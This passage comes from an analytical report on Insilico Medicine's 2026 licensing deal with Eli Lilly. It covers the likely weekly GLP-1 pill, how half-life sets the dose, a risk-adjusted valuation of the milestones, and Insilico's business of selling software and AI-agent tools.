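| Blocks NR3C1, the receptor for the stress hormone cortisol | Close to preclinical candidate | Insilico, worldwide |
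| Blocks NLRP3, an inflammation protein | Safety studies complete or nearly so | Shared equally with Hygtia |

Among the eight drugs, the weekly GLP-1 pill is the only one to which Insilico has visibly given up all its rights. It is also the only such preclinical drug on the whole August chart. Insilico wholly owns every other preclinical drug there except the Nav1.8 pain drug, which it still owns outside Greater China. If the chart includes any drug from Lilly's licence, it has to be the weekly GLP-1 pill.

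Lilly is by far the most likely undisclosed partner, though it could still be another company. Insilico has at least one other licence with a partner it won't name, for the pain drug in Greater China, so it may have a third. But that partner would have had to take worldwide rights to a GLP-1 pill within the same five months, and the Financial Times's sources would have had to be right about the money but wrong about the drug. Qilu, a Chinese drugmaker, also signed a deal with Insilico on heart and metabolic diseases during those months, but Insilico names Qilu and describes the work as research on new treatments.

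Lilly may have licensed other drugs besides the weekly pill that aren't on the charts, which Insilico describes as showing "selected" programs. The August chart lists 24 programs, and Insilico had 33 preclinical candidates by then, so at least nine are missing.

One of the missing programs is the daily GLP-1 pill, which was further along than the weekly one in November 2025 but appears on neither the March nor the August chart. Lilly may have taken both pills, which would help explain why the press release mentioned a portfolio. Alternatively, Insilico may have stopped work on the daily pill or left it off the charts.

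The target disease is also uncertain. The Financial Times mentioned diabetes, while the chart lists "metabolic diseases", which would include obesity. A company with a promising GLP-1 drug would almost certainly test it for both, so the difference matters less than it seems.

### Injections and pills

The drugs Lilly already sells help explain its interest in a weekly pill. One of them, tirzepatide, is a short chain of amino acids called a peptide. The stomach and gut would digest it, so patients inject it. They need only one injection a week because tirzepatide has a fatty attachment that binds to a protein in the blood, which slows the drug's removal from the body.

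Peptides can be taken as pills, but most of the dose is wasted. Novo Nordisk sells a pill form of its peptide semaglutide with an added ingredient that helps it through the stomach wall, but the body still absorbs only about 1% of the dose or less. Patients also have to take it on an empty stomach and wait half an hour before eating.

Small molecules avoid this problem. They are many times smaller than a peptide, they survive digestion, and factories can make them by ordinary chemistry. But it is hard to design one that works, because the GLP-1 receptor evolved to respond to a peptide that touches it in many places, and a small molecule has to produce the same response with far fewer points of contact.

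Lilly already has such a drug, orforglipron, a small-molecule GLP-1 pill that patients take once a day, with or without food. The FDA approved it for weight loss in April 2026, and Lilly sells it as Foundayo, though its sales are still tiny compared with tirzepatide's.

Patients currently choose between a weekly injection and a daily pill. A weekly pill would let them avoid both needles and daily doses. It might also help people who forget pills stay on treatment, which matters because those who stop taking GLP-1 drugs usually regain weight. For Lilly, it would also be a new molecule with its own patents, which could last well beyond 2036, when the main US patent on tirzepatide expires.

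### How long a weekly pill has to last

To work for a week, a pill has to stay in the body for a week. The usual measure is the half-life, the time it takes the body to remove half of the drug. After one half-life 50% remains, after two 25%, and so on. A week has 168 hours, so the fraction that remains after seven days is:

fraction left = 2^(−168 / half-life in hours)

If the half-life is 40 hours, a week is 4.2 half-lives, so only about 5% of the dose (2^(−4.2)) would remain when the next pill was due. If the half-life is 168 hours, or one week, 50% would remain.

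A drugmaker might try to make up for a short half-life with a larger dose. Suppose that a drug works only while the body contains at least 1 unit of it. Just before each pill the patient has 1 unit left, and the pill adds a dose D. By the time of the next pill, the amount has to be back down to exactly 1 unit:

fraction left × (1 + D) = 1

The table shows the dose this requires for several half-lives and the amount in the body just after each pill. It assumes the body absorbs the whole dose at once, which real bodies don't do, but the comparison between the rows still holds.

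| Half-life | How often taken | Left before the next dose | Dose needed | Highest amount in the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | Daily | 66% | 0.5 units | 1.5 units |
| 40 hours | Weekly | 5% | 17.4 units | 18.4 units |
| 84 hours | Weekly | 25% | 3.0 units | 4.0 units |
| 120 hours | Weekly | 38% | 1.6 units | 2.6 units |
| 168 hours | Weekly | 50% | 1.0 unit | 2.0 units |

A half-life of 40 hours is fine for a daily pill, since the amount in the body peaks at only 1.5 times its lowest level. If the same drug were taken once a week, the peak would have to be more than 18 times the amount the patient needs. Few people could tolerate that, because GLP-1 drugs often cause nausea and vomiting, especially at high doses. Tirzepatide works as a weekly injection because its half-life is about five days, or 120 hours.

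A drug with a 168-hour (one-week) half-life builds up slowly in the body. If a patient takes 1 unit a week, the amount just after each pill is 1 unit, then 1.5, then 1.75, gradually approaching 2. The slow buildup is less of a drawback than it would be for a painkiller, because doctors already raise the dose of GLP-1 drugs over several months to limit nausea.

### How good Insilico's weekly pill might be

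Insilico hasn't published a half-life for its drug. In the November presentation, Insilico Medicine referred to a "long predicted half-life" and "extremely low" clearance. Clearance is the volume of blood that the body completely frees of the drug each hour, and it largely determines the half-life:

half-life = 0.69 × volume of distribution / clearance

The volume of distribution reflects how widely the drug spreads through the body. For a drug with a volume of 100 litres, a half-life of 168 hours requires a clearance of about 0.4 litres an hour. Around 90 litres of blood pass through the liver each hour, so the liver could remove only a tiny fraction of the drug in that blood.

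The half-life in Insilico's description is a prediction. Before human trials, researchers estimate a drug's half-life in people from tests on animals and liver cells, and these estimates are commonly off by a factor of two. If Insilico predicted 168 hours and the true figure was 84, patients would need three times the dose, and the highest amount of the drug in the body would double. The drug might still work as a weekly pill, but with more nausea.

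Insilico also expects the pill to cause at least as much weight loss as an existing daily pill, which it didn't name. Nobody had tested Insilico's drug in people, so the comparison rests on animal and laboratory work.

Both of its GLP-1 drugs are also claimed to be "fully biased". When a drug activates the GLP-1 receptor, the cell starts two processes. One carries the useful signal, and the other, which involves proteins called arrestins, tends to pull the receptor inside the cell, where the drug can't reach it. A fully biased drug starts only the first process, so the receptor should keep responding. This would be particularly helpful in a weekly drug, which acts on the receptor almost continuously.

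A long half-life has a safety cost, because a patient who reacts badly can't get rid of the drug quickly. With a half-life of 40 hours, the amount in the body falls to 5% about a week after the last pill. With 168 hours, it takes a month. The risk isn't hypothetical for this kind of drug. Pfizer gave up danuglipron, its own GLP-1 pill, in April 2025 after one trial participant suffered a liver injury that the drug may have caused, as reported in BioWorld's *Articles Tagged with "Eli Lilly and Co."*

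If Lilly holds the weekly pill, Insilico gave up a lot to get the deal. Insilico had described its two GLP-1 drugs as the centre of its metabolic portfolio, and designed them to work at low doses so that patients could take them with its other pills. It now has to pair those pills with other companies' GLP-1 drugs. In one test of such a pairing, obese mice given Insilico's GIP-receptor blocker ISM0676 with Novo Nordisk's semaglutide lost up to 31.3% of their weight.

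Lilly did the same with orforglipron, which it licensed from the Japanese drugmaker Chugai in 2018, before anyone had tested it in people. Approval took nearly eight years. At that pace, a drug licensed in March 2026 would reach patients in late 2033 or 2034, two or three years before the tirzepatide patent expires.

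## April to December 2026: payments, delivery and other partners

The $115 million upfront payment in the March 2026 agreement is only 4.2% of the $2.75 billion headline value, but about twice Insilico's 2025 revenue of $56.2 million.

### How much Lilly has paid

Neither company has announced when Lilly paid, and Insilico Medicine doesn't name its largest customers in its accounts for the first half of 2026. It does break its revenue down by country, which narrows the possibilities.

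Insilico recorded $106.3 million of revenue in those six months, including $95.9 million from customers in the United States. Even if Lilly was the only American customer, Insilico could have recorded at most $95.9 million of the upfront payment by 30 June, leaving at least $19.1 million to record later.

Under IFRS 15, the international accounting standard for revenue, a company records revenue when it delivers what it promised, regardless of when the customer pays. A seller that only has to grant a licence can often record the whole fee on one day. If it also has to hand over data or do research as part of the same package, it may have to spread the fee over the time that work takes. Insilico recorded 99.5% of its first-half revenue over time.

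When a customer pays for work in advance, the supplier records the money as a "contract liability" until it does the work. To use an invented split, suppose that $100 million of Lilly's payment was for existing drugs and $15 million was for research. If Insilico had completed 90% of the drug handover by 30 June and had not begun the research, it would have recorded $90 million as revenue and $25 million as a contract liability.

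If Lilly had paid in full by the end of June, the real figures must be close to these. Insilico's contract liabilities rose from $2.1 million to $29.2 million over the six months. They could include at most $29.2 million of Lilly's money, so at least $85.8 million would have to be in revenue. That would leave no more than about $10 million from all other American customers, compared with $21.9 million from American customers a year earlier. Such a drop is possible because drug income is irregular, but Lilly may also have paid part of the sum after June.

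Insilico reported its first profit, $35.5 million, for the same six months, after a loss of $19.2 million a year earlier. If Lilly paid in full, its payment made up $86 million to $96 million of the revenue, and Insilico would have lost roughly $50 million to $60 million without it. Leah Liu, Insilico's head of capital markets, said on an investor call in August 2026 that the company had "made out-licensing a repeat business", but one very large payment is weak evidence of that. Zhavoronkov said that time would tell whether the profit would last. Insilico had $585 million in cash and similar investments, enough to cover about five years of losses at the rate estimated without Lilly's payment.

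Insilico's shares closed at HK$60.55 just before 14 April 2026, about two weeks after the Lilly announcement. That was two and a half times the December offer price, so the shares Lilly had bought for $5 million were worth about $12.5 million. The March deal probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the banks had already taken up their extra shares in January, which they normally do only when the market price is above the offer price.

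### What the $2.75 billion is worth

By 30 June 2026, Insilico had realised $308 million, or 2.8%, of the combined headline value of its deals, which was about $11 billion. Liu told investors that the company had "$10.6 billion more to capture in future milestones".

The 2.8% looks low partly because nine of the 16 deals date from 2026. The Takeda deal added about $600 million to the total, but it came in July, too late to add to the $308 million.

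The deals signed before 2026 had paid a larger share of their combined value, but still only about 6% to 8%, depending on how much of the revenue in the first half of 2026 came from them. Most of Liu's $10.6 billion will probably never be paid, because most drugs fail.

Published success rates allow a rough estimate for the Lilly agreement. The 2010 paper by Steven Paul that Zhavoronkov cited to investors is a suitable source, since Paul and his colleagues worked at Lilly. They estimated that 69% of preclinical candidates get through safety studies and into human trials. Of the drugs that enter each later stage, 54% get through Phase I, 34% through Phase II and 70% through Phase III, and regulators approve 91% of those submitted to them. The chance that a preclinical candidate reaches the market is therefore:

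0.69 × 0.54 × 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91 = 0.081, or about one in 12

The companies have not disclosed the milestones, so the payments and dates in the next table are invented, apart from the upfront payment and the total. Another assumption is that half of all approved drugs meet their sales targets. The last column discounts later payments by 10% a year, because money received in 2038 is worth less than the same amount today.

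| Event | Payment | Chance | Payment × chance | Years after signing | Value at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $115m | 100% | $115m | 0 | $115m |
| Human trials begin | $35m | 69% | $24m | 1 | $22m |
| Phase II begins | $100m | 37% | $37m | 3 | $28m |
| Phase III begins | $300m | 13% | $38m | 5 | $24m |
| Approval | $700m | 8% | $56m | 8 | $26m |
| Sales targets met | $1,500m | 4% | $61m | 12 | $19m |
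| Total | $2,750m | | $331m | | $234m |

On these assumptions, Insilico should expect $331 million before royalties. That was worth $234 million on the day of signing, or 8.5% of the headline value. The upfront payment made up half of the $234 million, and the sales milestones made up only 8%, although they are more than half of the headline value.

The amount Insilico receives could also be far from the average. If all the milestones depended on a single drug, there would be an 87% chance that the drug never reached Phase III and Insilico received $250 million or less. Spreading the same milestones over several drugs would make a result near the average more likely.

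Lilly's drugs may have different odds of success from those in Paul's figures. A drug for a proven target such as the GLP-1 receptor is less likely to fail in Phase II. If the Phase II success rate were 68% instead of 34%, the value at signing would rise to about $303 million. The joint research has worse odds because it starts without a molecule. In Paul's figures, only about half of the projects that begin screening produce a preclinical candidate, so milestones for the joint research would be worth about half as much, even before allowing for the longer wait.

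Feng Ren's estimate of a 60% to 70% chance for the "core" milestones is close to Paul's 69% for reaching human trials.

Insilico would also earn royalties on sales. Liu said that royalties range from high single digits to the mid-teens in most of Insilico's deals, while Zhavoronkov, on the same call, put the upper end in the low double digits. At 10%, a drug with annual sales of $5 billion would earn Insilico $500 million a year, and within six years the total would exceed all the milestones in the Lilly agreement. Insilico should therefore expect much less than the headline value, but royalties could take its earnings above that figure.

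The size of the deal was not unusual for Lilly. In September 2026 it put up $100 million, with billions more possible later, for a five-target deal with the Chinese drugmaker InnoCare (Taylor, 2026, *Lilly puts up $100M, plus billions on the backend*). Insilico's deals were not unusually large for the market either. Liu called their sizes "pretty standard" and said that the company accounted for about 7% of Chinese out-licensing deals in the first half of 2026, both by number and by value. Drugmakers don't seem to pay a large premium for molecules designed with AI, though similar prices would reflect better on Insilico if the other sellers' drugs were further along in development.

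### Progress since the signing

News searches on 6 December 2026 found no milestone payment, named drug candidate, trial start or change of terms under any of Lilly's agreements with Insilico.

By mid-August, Insilico Medicine had reported progress with four other partners: Hisun, Stemline, TaiGen and Hygtia. It mentioned Lilly only as a repeat customer and a source of new business. Ren's list of events that investors could expect in the second half of the year included none from the Lilly projects.

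It is too early to conclude much from this. At Insilico's average speed, the research Lilly commissioned in November 2025 might not produce a candidate until May 2027, and the research agreed in March 2026 might not until September 2027. The companies might also choose not to announce a success, because naming a candidate can reveal its target to competitors.

Lilly decides how quickly to develop the drugs it has licensed. Insilico Medicine noted in its annual report that the clinical progress of such drugs is "subject to partners' development plan". The weekly GLP-1 pill that Lilly probably holds was still preclinical in August. If Lilly takes it into human trials, the first public sign may be a trial registry entry under a Lilly code number, which outsiders could struggle to connect with Insilico.

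A large company can also deprioritize a drug that hasn't failed. On the August call, Zhavoronkov said, though not about Lilly, that a medium-sized buyer is sometimes a better choice than a big one with 100 programs, which might take a drug into Phase II and then lose interest.

### Other companies with access to the same tools

Lilly's exclusive rights cover particular drugs, and Insilico has continued to use Pharma.AI for other drugmakers. The table compares Insilico's four largest announced deals of 2026. The early payments from Servier, SK and Takeda include some money that depends on progress, while Lilly's early payment is entirely upfront.

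| Partner | Announced | Work | Early payments | Headline value | Early share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servier | Early 2026 | Cancer drugs | Up to $32m | $888m | 3.6% |
| Lilly | March | Existing oral drugs, and research on Lilly's targets | $115m | $2.75bn | 4.2% |
| SK Biopharmaceuticals | June | Drugs for immune-related brain disorders | Up to $18m | Over $2.5bn | 0.7% |
| Takeda | July | Drug discovery | About $60m | About $600m | 10% |

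SK's deal has nearly the same headline value as Lilly's but provides less than a sixth as much early money. Lilly got existing drugs, while SK is paying for a search that has not yet produced one. The Takeda agreement, which Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 1 July, may be worth more to Insilico than the SK deal, especially if many of the projects fail.

Insilico also signed or expanded research agreements with several Chinese companies, including Qilu, for heart and metabolic diseases, and China Medical System, for brain and autoimmune diseases. Lilly is active in all these fields, so some of this work could produce drugs that compete with Lilly's.

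The partners share Insilico's staff as well as its software. Zhavoronkov counted more than 20 programs for partners and more than 20 of Insilico's own. The company had 333 employees and consultants at the end of June. It classed 260 of them as professionals, or about six for each program. Outside contractors do much of the laboratory work, but a delay on one partner's project could still easily take scientists away from another's.

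Sharing may also help Lilly, since results from other partners' projects could improve the models that Insilico uses for Lilly's.

### Why Insilico prefers to sell drugs

On the August call, Zhavoronkov told investors that the market for drug-discovery software is "extremely tiny". He said drugmakers spend heavily on office programs and software for running trials, but not much on tools for early research. He argued that published estimates of the market are too high because they include drug licences and drugmakers' internal work.

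Insilico's results support him, at least for its own products. Software brought in $2.7 million in the first half of 2026, while drug work brought in 38 times as much.

He also argued that software loses value quickly. General-purpose models from the large AI companies are already good at finding targets and analysing clinical data, and he said in some areas they were "eating AI-powered drug-discovery companies' lunch". He expected Insilico to keep its advantage in chemistry, where he counted more than 700 prediction tasks and said the general models were far behind on many of them. This is partly a sales pitch, and he admitted to being "a little biased" about the tests Insilico had designed.

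Even he forecast a short lead for Insilico, saying he did not expect competitors to catch up for at least a year and a half. A patent on a new drug normally lasts 20 years from filing, so a good molecule can keep earning money long after the software used to design it is out of date.

Zhavoronkov said Insilico could easily increase its short-term profits by selling every drug as early as possible, but would rather hold some until several buyers compete for them. For example, he did not want to license Target Z, the undisclosed pain target, cheaply. By contrast, Insilico licensed the Lilly drugs before any human trial. If they include the GLP-1 pill, licensing early makes sense, because the pill's target is already proven and a trial would add less to its price.

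He also said that a licensing deal usually takes about nine months from the first presentation of a drug to the signing, and sometimes six. On that schedule, Lilly would have first looked at the drugs it licensed in March 2026 sometime between June and September 2025, before it signed the research collaboration in November. The March deal may therefore not have been a response to how well the collaboration was going.

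### Opening the tools to AI agents

While Insilico was telling investors that the value lay in drugs, it was also making its software easier for other companies to use. It has connected many of its tools to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets AI agents operate external software. Customers can now use these tools from general-purpose agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

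Suppose a chemist wants a version of a molecule that lasts longer in the liver. Previously, the chemist would have had to open Chemistry42, set up a design run, move the results to another application and compare the scores. With the new connection, the chemist can describe the goal in ordinary language. The agent runs the design tool, sends the results to the tool that predicts how the body handles a drug, and returns a short list. The chemist still has to judge the molecules and have them made.

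In the second quarter of 2026, Insilico launched Chemistry42+, which coordinates such work itself or through other companies' agents. This could attract customers who don't want to learn specialised software, but they could also be easier to lose, because a chemist who only talks to an agent may not notice if it switches to a competitor's tool.

### The case for selling the tools

Drugmakers are no longer the only customers in the software market, which is the best argument against Zhavoronkov's view of it. Companies that build AI models want them to be good at chemistry and biology, and some have far more to spend on this than a drugmaker's research department. Insilico sells these companies training for their models through Science MMAI Gym, and in the summer of 2026 it began to offer paid testing. It also charges for yearly access to its data and is exploring a share of the revenue from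 the finished models.

This business grew quickly in the autumn. On 21 September, Insilico announced an agreement with an AI laboratory, worth tens of millions of dollars, to develop and sell biology models (Insilico Medicine, *英矽智能达成数千万美元AI模型共建合作，携手开发并商业化生物学领域基础模型*, 2026). Even $20 million would be four times Insilico's 2025 software revenue. The company's shares rose after the news, according to Yicai Global's *Insilico Jumps After Signing Deal to Develop Biology AI Models* (2026).

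Software income is also steadier than income from drug deals, so a larger software business would make the company less dependent on signing another deal like Lilly's every year. The software business can lead to drug deals too, as it may have done with Lilly, so its revenue alone doesn't show its full value.

The main danger is that Insilico will train its own competitors. Zhavoronkov said that general models could beat Insilico's own on some tasks if their developers worked with Insilico to improve them. Each improvement earns Insilico a fee but also gives drugmakers another way to design molecules without it. Zhavoronkov argues that a model good at a few tasks can't replace the experience of taking 33 molecules to the preclinical candidate stage.
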